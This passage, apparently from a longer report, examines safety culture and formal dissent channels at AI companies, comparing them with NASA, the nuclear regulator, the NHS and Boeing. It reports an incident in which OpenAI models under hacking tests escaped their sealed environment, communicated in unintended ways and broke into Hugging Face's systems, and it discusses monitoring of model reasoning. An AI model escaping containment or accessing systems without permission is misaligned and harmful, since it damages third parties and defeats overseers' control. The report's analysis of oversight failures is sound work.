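On September 29, 2026, a New York Times investigation by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported a more serious case. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reprints its opening. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees e-mailed top executives because they were worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during tests. The company needed these tests to measure what the models could do and to keep them secure.

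According to the Times, which saw the messages, executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The two employees said the company added no security measures. They spoke anonymously because they had no permission to discuss the matter.

A longer Chinese account of the investigation, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that staff had raised such concerns for months. They had also asked whether the software OpenAI used to manage everyday security was itself vulnerable. The two employees said the company either ignored the question or acted too slowly each time. Staff said that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its head of information security, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not deeply involved.

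OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to security, took every report or concern seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He said that OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and was improving its practices, but recognised that it had to move faster. In the published accounts, he spoke in general terms and did not dispute what the e-mails said or explain why the executives answered as they did.

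Executives did answer the two employees, although the Times wrote that the company ignored them. If the reported answer is complete, it addressed only the schedule, when the employees had asked about monitoring. At the *Challenger* teleconference, NASA's managers at least argued about whether the seals would hold. Here, the executives apparently relied on the release date without claiming that the monitoring was adequate, so nobody had to show that the tests were safe or that they were dangerous. A fuller account of the exchange might reflect better on the executives, for instance if they had promised to add the monitoring later or had judged other protections sufficient.

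The Times also described outside researchers who had trouble getting OpenAI's attention. The security firm Hacktron found a way into the company's systems, and Stuckey at first disparaged its efforts in a shared chat channel. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the firm $6,500. OpenAI did not process another researcher's report about exposed ChatGPT conversations until he contacted people he knew at the company. Pusateri said that OpenAI acts immediately on weaknesses that outside researchers report. These incidents support the employees' claim that OpenAI handled warnings badly, but they weaken the argument that deadlines were the cause, because the researchers were not asking anyone to postpone a release.

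Former staff describe a similar preference for speed. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that five people told Reuters employees had raised security worries with OpenAI's leaders and board since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. The main worry was that spies could steal the company's technology, and fixing that can slow everyone's work for years without delaying any particular launch. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions showed the programme was working. One person familiar with the company's change of strategy said that in August 2026 an executive reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure.

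### Would monitoring have prevented the Hugging Face incident?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two of its models in a sealed environment. While trying to complete their tasks, the models got out onto the internet and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed the incident two days later.

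OpenAI might have avoided the incident if it had listened to the two employees. The best evidence for this is in OpenAI's own technical report on the incident, published in August. The company has since introduced a system that examines models' written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI says that if the system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

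Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the alerts OpenAI had and how staff responded. In May, an internal team saw agents communicating in unintended ways and accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but on-call staff decided that the test could continue. In early July, responders found a serious compromise, took the affected service offline and made repairs. The hacking tests restarted on July 7, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

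Preventing the breach therefore depended on several things going right. To use invented numbers, suppose there was a 70% chance that OpenAI would have had the monitoring ready in time if it had acted on the e-mails, a 90% chance that the monitoring would have caught the activity, and a 60% chance that staff would then have stopped the test. The chance of preventing the breach would be 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6, or about 38%. If staff had been 95% likely to stop the test, it would rise to about 60%, which is why the June decision matters as much as the e-mails.

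OpenAI's new rules are meant to raise that last number by shifting the burden of proof. If the responders can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. In June, the test continued unless someone decided that it had to stop. The new rule will also interrupt harmless tests, and it is unclear how long staff will put up with that.

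Vaughan's account fits some of this history, since several people saw models do something forbidden and the testing went on. But normalisation requires people to examine an anomaly and accept it, and OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July. Part of the problem seems to have been that the people who decided in July were not the ones who knew in May. Jakub Pachocki's explanation, that the company had underestimated the model, would also explain the missing monitoring without any deadline pressure, although the e-mails suggest some staff had not underestimated it.

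The tests themselves had an even weaker link to a release date. OpenAI says that the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that it never intended to release. The executives' reported answer concerned models that were due for release, and they may not have had this one in mind. Acting on the e-mails would probably have reduced the danger, perhaps by a lot, but the published evidence can't show that it would have prevented the breach.

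### Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants

In three and a half years at OpenAI, David Robinson helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches. He then resigned and explained why in the Atlantic essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published on October 3, 2026.

Robinson described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices. But he complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026). OpenAI relies on what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. Robinson argued that this works only while failures are small enough to learn from, and that they no longer are.

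The former OpenAI safety staffer wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power and aviation. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes his call for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". With enough layers, one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that AI companies don't know how to work this way "but other people do". OpenAI answered that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It had shelved the launch of a new Astra model that same week.

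Robinson's argument is strongest on the burden of proof. A nuclear operator needs a licence and has to satisfy a regulator that the plant is safe, regardless of its own schedule. If Ruth worked under such a rule, a test that had cut off a third of its attempts would not count, and she wouldn't need the courage to object to it. The comparison is weaker on the technical side. Engineers can calculate how a reactor behaves when a pump fails, but nobody can yet do the same for a large language model, so it is less clear what developers would calculate in the extra planning time.

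Nuclear plants also face production pressure. In late 2001, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks. The owner objected, and the commission let the plant run until February. Workers then found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. The commission's inspector general concluded in 2002 that the commission had informally begun to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant. Written rules put the burden of proof on the operator, but the cost of a shutdown had helped shift it to the commission.

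### What can be said for deadlines

Deadlines can also prompt people to raise objections. Connie Gersick followed eight project teams for "Time and Transition in Work Teams" (1988), and each changed direction about halfway between its first meeting and its deadline. Members noticed how much time had gone, dropped approaches that weren't working and looked for outside advice. Without a deadline, they might have put this off. The *Challenger* engineers had written memos about the seals for months, but Thiokol recommended against flying only when the launch was due the next morning. If Gersick's pattern holds at AI companies, the best time to ask Ruth's team for doubts would be halfway through testing, when there is still time for a nine-day rerun.

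Delay also has drawbacks, and some precautions turn out to be unnecessary. OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, for fear of misuse. Many academics thought the danger overblown or the caution a publicity stunt, as Fortune (2025) recounts, and the company released the whole model months later. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, has since accused it of rewriting the history of that release. He objected that the company, in a statement, seemed to require overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone could slow down. The uneventful release doesn't settle their dispute, because a check that finds nothing 19 times out of 20 can still be worthwhile if the one fault it finds is serious.

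Some faults also appear only when the public uses a product. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, said in 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him as an example of what is wrong with the industry. He is right about many faults, such as confusing answers or unexpected uses, but that doesn't justify waiting until after release to find out whether an agent can break into other people's computers.

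Whether Ruth's delay is worth its cost depends on who bears the harm. Suppose a nine-day delay would cost the company $20 million, the agent has a 2% chance of causing $5 billion of damage, and the rerun would prevent 80% of such cases. The delay then saves 0.02 × 0.8 × $5 billion, or $80 million on average, and is clearly worthwhile. But if the company would pay for only a fifth of the damage, waiting saves it only $16 million on average, and a director who looks only at the company's accounts will launch. If the possible damage were $500 million, the delay would save an average of $8 million, and launching on time would be reasonable even for someone who counted everyone's losses.

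The director may have an option between a full launch and a full delay. If the company had a tested earlier version ready, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, it could release that on the planned day and wait for Ruth's results before replacing it. If this cut the cost of waiting from $20 million to $5 million, the rerun would pay for itself in both cases when the director counted all the damage. In the $5 billion case, it would pay for itself even if she counted only the company's share.

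## Formal channels for dissent inside a company

Suppose Ruth finds out that Tom left the truncated test out of his report. She could go to the director, who made life hard for the last manager with a reason to delay, or email the chief executive, who has never heard of her. A dissent channel would give her another route. It is a formal procedure that takes an objection past the objector's own manager and requires someone to answer it. The name comes from the US State Department, which set up a Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for diplomats who disagreed with its policy.

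Many companies have channels that look similar. Under an open-door policy, an executive invites staff to drop in but doesn't have to act on what they say. A misconduct hotline takes reports of broken rules, so it wouldn't cover what Ruth's friend did, which was to choose a time limit that turned out to be too short. A suggestion box collects ideas that nobody has to answer.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three routes for the company's staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous line for reporting violations of its safety framework. Neither the forum nor the anonymous line would suit an objection like Ruth's well, because she can't wait for the next round of improvements and alleges no violation.

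### Features that matter

Whether Ruth can use a channel depends on who may use it and what counts as a concern. A channel for employees only is no help to a contractor who runs the tests. If the channel accepts only alleged violations, Ruth must either accuse a friend or keep quiet.

Anonymity helps less than one might expect. Only a handful of people have read the raw logs, so an anonymous note about them would cast suspicion on those few. Anonymity also makes it harder to question the objector, unless the system lets both sides exchange messages without revealing who she is.

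The person who rules on Ruth's objection should understand the test and should not be the one whose decision she is challenging. The deadline for an answer has to fall before the step she objects to, so a promise to reply within 30 days doesn't help her if the launch is six days away. Written reasons let her check whether the decision-maker understood her point, and an appeal lets her challenge the answer if they didn't.

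The power to halt work is the strongest feature a dissent channel can have and the hardest to grant widely. If any of 200 testers could stop a launch, and each had an independent 1% chance of doing so mistakenly, the chance of at least one mistaken halt would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A company could limit the delay from mistaken halts by letting one person pause a launch for two days and requiring a panel to extend the pause.

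### NASA's formal dissent

NASA set up its formal dissent procedure after the *Columbia* disaster. Under its rules for space flight projects, a team member who disagrees with a decision can either support it anyway or raise a formal dissent. The dissent must concern an issue important enough for higher managers to review promptly.

The two sides then write a joint document setting out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends. They send it to the next level of management and notify the level above that. If time is short, they can present the case orally and write it up later. The manager's written decision goes to the dissenter and into the project's records. The dissenter can appeal as far as NASA's administrator.

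The joint document would stop Tom from reducing Ruth's note to "minor timeout noise", because both would have to sign a statement that the software cut off a third of the attempts. But Ruth would have to give up anonymity and argue openly with her manager.

NASA also has technical authorities, who are senior engineers and safety officials with funding and reporting lines separate from the projects they check. In June 2006, two of the most senior, chief engineer Christopher Scolese and safety chief Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might still come off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch. He argued that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle, and that waiting would create worse schedule pressure later. Scolese and O'Connor put their objection in writing but did not appeal, because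 they agreed that the crew could get home safely. The flight went well, but that doesn't show who was right about the risk.

In that case, the procedure worked for two people who already had the administrator's attention. NASA does not appear to publish how many formal dissents its staff raise or how many succeed, so it is hard to tell how well it works for junior engineers.

NASA's rules have not prevented newer problems. In July 2025, more than 280 current and former staff addressed a public "formal dissent", the Voyager Declaration, to the agency's acting head. They objected to budget cuts and to changing the technical authorities for any reason other than safety. In February 2026, NASA published an investigation of the 2024 test flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, which had thruster failures on its way to the space station. The new administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the most troubling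 failure was in decision-making and leadership, not hardware.

### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission have two formal ways to dissent. Before a decision, someone who is supposed to approve a document can refuse and write down why, and the reasons go to the manager who has to sign it. The commission calls this non-concurrence. Once the commission has taken a position, an employee can file a differing professional opinion.

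A senior manager then appoints a panel of three, one of them chosen from names the employee suggests. The panel studies the issue and writes a report, the head of the office decides, and the employee can appeal to the commission's top staff official. Letting the objector help choose the panel is unusual. Ruth could use her suggestions to make sure that at least one member knows how hacking tests work.

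The best-known case also shows how slow the procedure can be. Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. He filed his opinion in July 2013. The panel and the head of the office disagreed with him, and he lost his appeal in September 2014. He received written reasons, but the plant ran throughout those 14 months. Non-concurrence would be the better procedure for objecting to a release six days away.

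Staff file only a handful of differing opinions a year. They may settle most disagreements earlier, or they may think filing is pointless or dangerous. Some evidence supports the second explanation. In a 2018 internal study of reprisals, some employees who had used the formal procedures believed that doing so had harmed their ratings or careers. In 2016, seven of the commission's engineers petitioned it as private citizens about an electrical weakness in nearly all US reactors, using a procedure meant for the public.

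Pressure on the commission has since grown. In a May 2025 executive order, President Trump directed it to rewrite its rules and decide on new reactors within 18 months, and the following month he dismissed one of its members. Engineers who want more time for a safety question will probably find it harder to get, regardless of what the procedure allows.

### Guardians in the National Health Service

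Staff in England's National Health Service (NHS) can take concerns to a person, called a Freedom to Speak Up Guardian, instead of following a procedure. Robert Francis, a lawyer who had led an inquiry into appalling care at a hospital in Stafford, recommended the role in 2015. Every NHS trust (an organisation that runs hospitals or other services) now has at least one guardian.

A worker contacts the guardian, who listens, agrees with the worker on what to do, and takes the concern to someone who can act on it. The guardian keeps the worker's name confidential if asked, follows up to get a reply, and later asks whether the worker would speak up again. Guardians also report to the trust's board. They can take an objection past a manager, but they don't investigate or make decisions and can't stop an operation, so they rely on persuasion to get an answer.

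The National Guardian's Office, which trains and supports the guardians, has published figures that have no equivalent at NASA or any AI company. Guardians handled 7,087 cases in the year to March 2018, 32,167 in the year to March 2024 and more than 38,000 the year after. In 2023–24, staff raised about 10% of cases anonymously, and about four in five of those who gave feedback said they would speak up again. In 4% of cases, staff said they had suffered for speaking up.

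About 6,000 of that year's cases (19%) involved patient safety or quality of care, in a workforce of roughly 1.5 million. Many more were about colleagues' behaviour. A guardian at an AI company might likewise deal mostly with complaints about rude managers and only occasionally hear about a weak safety test.

In July 2025, a review by Penny Dash recommended that the national office should not continue as a separate body. The government agreed, though trusts will keep their own guardians.

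### Boeing's reporting channels

In February 2024, a panel of 24 experts convened by the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, reported on Boeing's safety culture. Congress had ordered the review after two crashes of the 737 Max killed 346 people. The panel examined thousands of pages of documents and interviewed more than 250 people.

Boeing had many reporting channels, including a company-wide system called Speak Up. The panel found that employees were often unsure which to use because there were so many, and that many preferred to tell their managers. Interviewees doubted that the systems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had changed how it managed the engineers who check designs on the regulator's behalf, which left fewer opportunities to interfere with them, but managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that determine who is laid off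 first.

The panel also described a disconnect between senior managers and everyone else over safety culture. Executives could point to posters, training and a portal, while people on the factory floor could not explain how the system worked.

Boeing later said that employees had filed more than five times as many Speak Up reports in the first two months of 2024 as a year earlier. The rise does not necessarily mean that staff trusted the system more, because a panel had blown out of a 737 Max in flight on January 5 and the company had urged everyone to report problems.

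### What AI companies offer on paper

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), revised on January 12, comes closest to a published dissent channel. It covers safety concerns "that are not being addressed through discussion and collaboration", even if nobody has done anything wrong. Its examples include gaps in launch processes and weak monitoring. Contractors and interns can use it too. Staff can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, an anonymous service that OpenAI introduced in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance can reply through the line without learning who the person is.

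Compliance and relevant experts then ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They can let the decision stand or pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The same policy at Ruth's company would suit her well. She complains that the advisory group never learned about the truncated attempts, which a reviewer could confirm in an afternoon.

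OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but it sets neither target for safety concerns. Compliance tells the person who raised the concern when the review is over, but does not have to give written reasons. The policy does not mention an appeal or a pause during the review, and OpenAI stresses that the review is not a formal investigation.

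OpenAI published an earlier version in October 2024. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised that version because its channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The new version gives safety concerns a separate track, but those concerns still go first to a department of the company.

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial because it covers only suspected violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Anthropic keeps its broader whistleblowing policy internal. Reports under the published policy went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they were about that officer. Staff who thought a release broke the rules therefore reported it by default to one of the two people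 who had approved it. In February 2026, Anthropic added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

Most of the evidence on the other companies comes from their own descriptions of their policies, given in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The survey is part of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and the answers from Google DeepMind and xAI are in an earlier round from late 2025. The table compares the companies.

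| Company | What the public can read | Covers safety concerns when no rule is broken? | Deadline for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Yes | None for safety concerns |
| Anthropic | Policy on violations of its safety framework | Yes, by its own account | None found |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Yes, by its own account | 90 days, by its own account |
| Meta | Summary in its code of conduct | Yes, by its own account | None found |
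| Microsoft | Code of conduct and reporting portal | Yes | None announced |
| xAI | No policy | No, only violations of law | None |

Google DeepMind also said that staff can escalate a concern, even to regulators, if the company misses its deadlines. If the unpublished policy matches this description, it is the only one of the six with a firm timetable, though 90 days is much too slow for a launch decision.

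Meta was still developing a procedure for reporting AI risks in 2026. It would allow anonymous reports, all of which would eventually reach the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, among others. Sending objections to people who can act on them is sensible, but those people may also have made the decision in dispute.

In November 2025, Microsoft added an option to its internal reporting portal for concerns about how the company develops or deploys its technology. The change followed protests over the Israeli military's use of its cloud services, so employees may use the option more to object to the company's customers than to its testing.

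xAI said that staff could report anonymously, but described no technical measures to protect their identity. It did not answer the 2026 survey.

### Ratings of these policies

The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which is also running the staff survey, began a campaign in July 2025 to get companies to publish their policies. According to *Call on AI Companies*, five of the six companies it targeted had not done so. Anthropic then published its policy, leaving four that had not. One company, which the initiative did not name, responded with a cease-and-desist letter.

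AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels of transparency. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy. At Level 1, it publishes the policy. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how the system works, such as how many reports it received and what happened to the people who made them. No company had reached Level 2. AIWI notes that Anthropic has informally shared some information about the use of its channel in a review with METR, and that it would be the first to reach Level 2 if it published a regular report. Level 2 reporting is common elsewhere. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

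The Future of Life Institute scored the policies of nine companies, not including Microsoft, on 29 items, each from 0 to 10. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google DeepMind 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. The institute gave no points where it had no information, so a low score may mean either that a policy is bad or that the company hasn't made it public.

Some of the scores are hard to reconcile with the documents. OpenAI received 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, although its policy offers it. It also received 10 for acknowledging reports quickly and 10 for giving feedback on time, although those targets apply only to misconduct. The overall score is an average of five category averages. Correcting the first item would raise OpenAI from 5.4 to 5.6. Scoring the two deadlines as 0, to reflect what someone with a safety concern would experience, would then lower it to 4.8. A few debatable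 judgements can therefore change a company's score by more than the gap between the top three companies.

None of the 29 points covers whether work stops while someone considers an objection, which may matter more to Ruth than anything on the list. The institute drew its standards from general guidance on whistleblowing, where the typical case is a fraud that investigators can look into for months.

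Both sets of ratings are based on documents, not performance, as AIWI openly states. The institute has a separate indicator for companies' track records, but it draws largely on press reports and court cases, which cover only disputes that became public. The institute found no recorded incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, none of which had published a policy. This may mean that their staff are content or that they are keeping quiet. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its seven reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason to read the grades with care, but it doesn't explain why every company scored 0 for measuring whether its own system works.

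### Do channels produce voice?

The growth in NHS cases is the most obvious evidence that they do, but a guardian may receive concerns that staff would otherwise have taken to a manager or a union. The NHS staff survey is a rough check. In 2021, about 62% of respondents said they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them. The figure was about the same in 2024, although guardians' caseloads had grown by more than half. Only around half were confident that their organisation would address the concern. Guardians may have prevented a decline during a period of strikes and staff shortages, but the survey doesn't show that they made people feel safer. The Future of Life Institute suggests that 70% of an AI company's staff should agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, a standard the NHS would probably not meet.

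A larger American study is more encouraging. Researchers at George Washington University analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed companies and found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may not be the cause, since a well-run company might both encourage reports and break fewer laws. The finding also may not extend to AI safety objections, because fines measure misconduct and releasing an under-tested model is often legal.

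Formal channels can turn ordinary disagreement into a grievance. If Ruth files a concern, her friend may feel accused and Tom may start choosing his words as if a lawyer will read them. Colleagues who might have fixed the test in an informal conversation now have positions to defend. This is a good argument for OpenAI's decision to handle safety concerns without a formal investigation. But a formal process also gives a nuclear engineer a panel, written reasons and an appeal. A company could keep some of the benefits of both by first requiring a short conversation within a day or two, and then a joint statement like NASA's.

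Another objection is that a company can use a channel to deflect criticism. When the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed two employees' warnings, the company's spokesman mentioned its internal channels, although the employees had reached top executives without them. A channel also lets a company call any other route improper. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Turner, Scorah and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI accused the three researchers it dismissed of handling sensitive information "outside established company procedures", which the three deny.

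AI staff seem to share some of this suspicion. In interviews and an anonymous survey by AIWI, many did not know or understand their company's reporting system, and some suspected that a report would achieve nothing or be a trap. One former employee said that managers automatically found out when someone took whistleblowing training. AIWI does not say how many people it spoke to, and they may not be typical.

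Defenders of formal channels can reply that most people try to raise concerns inside the company anyway. Three-quarters of those who received awards from the US financial regulator's whistleblower programme in 2021 had done so first. Without a formal channel, these people still object, but nobody has to record their objections or reply to them.

A channel can also work without anyone using it. In the earlier example, the advisory group learned of about 22% of the team's serious concerns because Tom passed on only 30% of those he heard. Suppose Ruth's team could send concerns straight to the group, and did so for a fifth of those that Tom dropped. The group would then learn of 0.9 × (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 34%. But if Tom began passing on 60% himself because he knew his staff could go around him, the group would learn of 43% even if nobody used the channel. The number of reports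 therefore doesn't show whether a channel is working, since a lack of reports might mean that Tom is passing on more concerns himself or that his staff have given up.

A company could provide better data by publishing how many safety concerns it received, how many it answered before the decision in question, how often the decision changed, and how many of the people who raised concerns still worked there a year later. It would also need to ask staff, through an outside body, which concerns they had kept to themselves. A company with only a few cases a year could pool its figures with other companies' so that nobody could identify the people involved.

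A trial would give a clearer answer. A company could open a new channel to half of its testing teams, chosen at random, and to the rest six months later. If the channel helps people speak up, the first group should report withholding fewer concerns than those still waiting. If it only puts in writing what people already say in conversation, filings should rise while the number of withheld concerns stays the same. If it serves mostly to make the company look responsive, staff should get many polite replies, many of them after the launch.

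## What it means for an objection to be heard

Suppose Ruth uses a dissent channel, and her note about the hacking test reaches the director. Her objection counts as heard only if the director also weighs it on its merits and answers with reasons. In everyday speech, people also say they were heard when someone merely acknowledged their objection, or that they weren't heard when the decision went against them. A company that used either meaning would misjudge how well it listens.

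### Why acknowledgement is too little

The director might reply within the hour, thank Ruth warmly, say that the company takes testing seriously and promise to bear her point in mind, but still go ahead with the launch. The director could have sent the same message without opening Ruth's note, or sent it to a tester who had found a different fault.

Weighing an objection means being willing to change the decision if the evidence is strong enough. If the director would have launched even if the test software had cut off 95% of the attempts, she didn't weigh the objection. Ruth can't observe the director's willingness directly, but she can ask her what result would have led to a delay. A director who has thought about the objection can usually answer.

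Asking staff whether they feel heard won't establish whether their objections were heard. "Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice" (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) reports an experiment in which students received a work target. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change the target, and some not at all. Students who spoke afterwards thought the procedure was less fair than those who spoke beforehand did, but fairer than those who never spoke did. A company could therefore raise its survey scores by collecting opinions on decisions it has already made.

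The reported answer to the two OpenAI employees who e-mailed about monitoring shows that a reply can also give a reason and still be inadequate. The release schedule is a legitimate consideration, but weighing an objection means comparing the drawbacks of delay with the risk.

### Why getting one's way is too much

Suppose instead the director calculates that the agent would cross the danger threshold only if at least half of the cut-off attempts would have succeeded with more time. She has a tester rerun 40 of them overnight, and three succeed. She launches on schedule and sends Ruth the calculation. Ruth's objection didn't stop the launch, but it is hard to see what more the director should have done to hear her.

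An objection can be heard even if the company decides against it. Otherwise, a company could hear everyone only by giving in to everyone, including people who are wrong. When staff disagree, a director can hear all of them but can't do what they all want. For example, one engineer might say that a new agent is not ready, while another says that a delay would leave customers using an older agent with a known security hole.

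The definition requires a reply, even from a director who has done the most important part by weighing the objection carefully. If she forgot to reply, Ruth couldn't tell whether the objection had been ignored, and nobody would correct the director if she had misread the note. Giving reasons also affects whether people speak up again. In "Voice Resilience" (2019), King, Ryan and Van Dyne found that people whose suggestions managers had turned down were more willing to do so after a considerate explanation. Okuyama and colleagues likewise report that good past experiences of speaking up encourage hospital staff to do it again.

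### How managers respond to being challenged

In "The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up" (2012), Ethan Burris distinguished challenging voice, or speaking up to change or stop an accepted practice, from supportive voice, or speaking up to preserve one. Across three studies, managers gave lower performance ratings to people who challenged them and were less likely to endorse their ideas. They tended to see challengers as more threatening and less loyal.

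A readiness objection is nearly always a challenge, since raising one means asking the company to stop doing what it planned. Ruth could make hers sound more supportive by pointing out that the company's own safety framework requires a valid test, though she would be asking for the same rerun. That may be good tactics for Ruth, but it is a bad sign for the company if her wording determines whether a weak test goes through.

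Other research has looked at who speaks, how and where:

- Whiting, Maynes and colleagues (2012) ran three laboratory studies in which they varied the speaker's expertise and trustworthiness, whether the message offered a solution, and how early it came. The speaker, the message and the setting all made some difference to how people rated the employee.
- Lam, Lee and Sui (2019) found that managers endorsed direct messages more readily than indirect ones, especially when the speaker was polite and credible.
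- Isaakyan, Sherf and colleagues (2021) found that managers were more open to ideas that employees raised in private, because public ones threatened their image.

The finding on directness adds to the case against hints, and the one on privacy suggests that Ruth should speak to the director before the review meeting instead of during it. But colleagues don't hear an objection made in private, so five people could each raise the same fault with the director without learning that the others had noticed it.

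These studies mostly measured whether managers liked an idea or the person who offered it, not whether the idea was right. A manager who rejects most challenges might be defensive, or might be getting a lot of bad ones. The studies are therefore better evidence of which objections managers receive well than of whether managers distinguish good objections from bad ones.

### Deaf organisations

Some organisations fail to respond however clearly people speak. Peirce, Smolinski and Rosen called this the deaf ear syndrome in "Why Sexual Harassment Complaints Fall on Deaf Ears" (1998), and blamed poor procedures, managers who explained complaints away, and inertia. Aled Jones and Daniel Kelly applied the idea to healthcare in "Deafening silence?" (2014), arguing that inquiries into hospital scandals too often conclude that staff kept quiet when some had spoken and nobody had acted. At the hospital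 in Stafford whose failures led to the NHS guardians, the nurse Helene Donnelly filed around 100 reports about the emergency department.

A company has to know whether its staff aren't speaking up or its managers aren't listening, because training people to be braver would have done nothing for Donnelly. Ignoring staff can also lead them to stop speaking up. De Vries, Jehn and Terwel (2012) surveyed healthcare staff about "pseudo voice", in which managers ask for opinions they don't intend to use. Staff who suspected this spoke up less and had more conflict with each other. After a few years, an executive might truthfully say that nobody complains, because staff have stopped trying.

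### The decision-maker's problem

Executives can reasonably argue that most objections may be wrong, even when staff are good at spotting trouble. Suppose a company plans 100 releases, of which 5 are unready. Staff object to 4 of those 5, but also to 19 of the 95 sound releases. Only 4 of their 23 objections (17%) are right.

These objections are still informative. Before anyone speaks, a release has a 5% chance of being unready. An objection raises that to 17%, and the lack of one lowers it to 1.3%. But most of the objections the director hears will be false alarms. There is about a 38% chance that the first five are all wrong, and by then she may have stopped reading them carefully.

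Whether the director should pause a release when someone objects depends on how much damage a bad release would do. Suppose each pause does 1 unit of damage and always finds the fault if there is one. Pausing on all 23 objections then does 23 units of damage and prevents 4 failures. If each failure would do V units of damage, pausing every time is worthwhile when 4V is greater than 23, or V is greater than 5.75. A director who believes that a bad release does six times as much damage as a pause should therefore pause every time, even though 19 of the 23 pauses will find no fault.

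The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In the second and third rows below, staff still object to 80% of unready releases and 20% of sound ones.

| Assumption | Right objections | Wrong objections | Pausing pays if averting a failure is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 19 | 5.75 |
| Only 1 release in 100 is unready | 0.8 | 19.8 | 25.75 |
| 20 releases in 100 are unready | 16 | 16 | 2 |
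| Staff object to twice as many sound releases | 4 | 38 | 10.5 |
| A pause finds the fault only half the time | 4 | 19 | 11.5 |
| Each pause costs 3 units | 4 | 19 | 17.25 |

The director can also do better than pausing every time by checking each objection first. Suppose a quick check, like rerunning 40 attempts overnight, uses 0.1 units and clears 15 of the 19 false alarms and none of the real ones. The 23 checks use 2.3 units and the remaining pauses use 8, for a total of 10.3. The policy is now worthwhile if averting a failure is worth more than about 2.6 units. Weighing objections therefore makes it less burdensome to act on them.

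Suppose that an executive thinks averting a failure is worth 4 units and Ruth thinks it is worth 50. The executive should pause only if an objection has more than a 25% chance of being right, while Ruth would pause at anything over 2%. They can agree on every test result and on the 17% figure and still disagree about whether to pause. More evidence about the agent won't settle this unless it moves the probability below 2% or above 25%. This is another reason for the director to explain her answer. Otherwise, Ruth could spend a week collecting logs when the disagreement is about how much harm a bad release would do.

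### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

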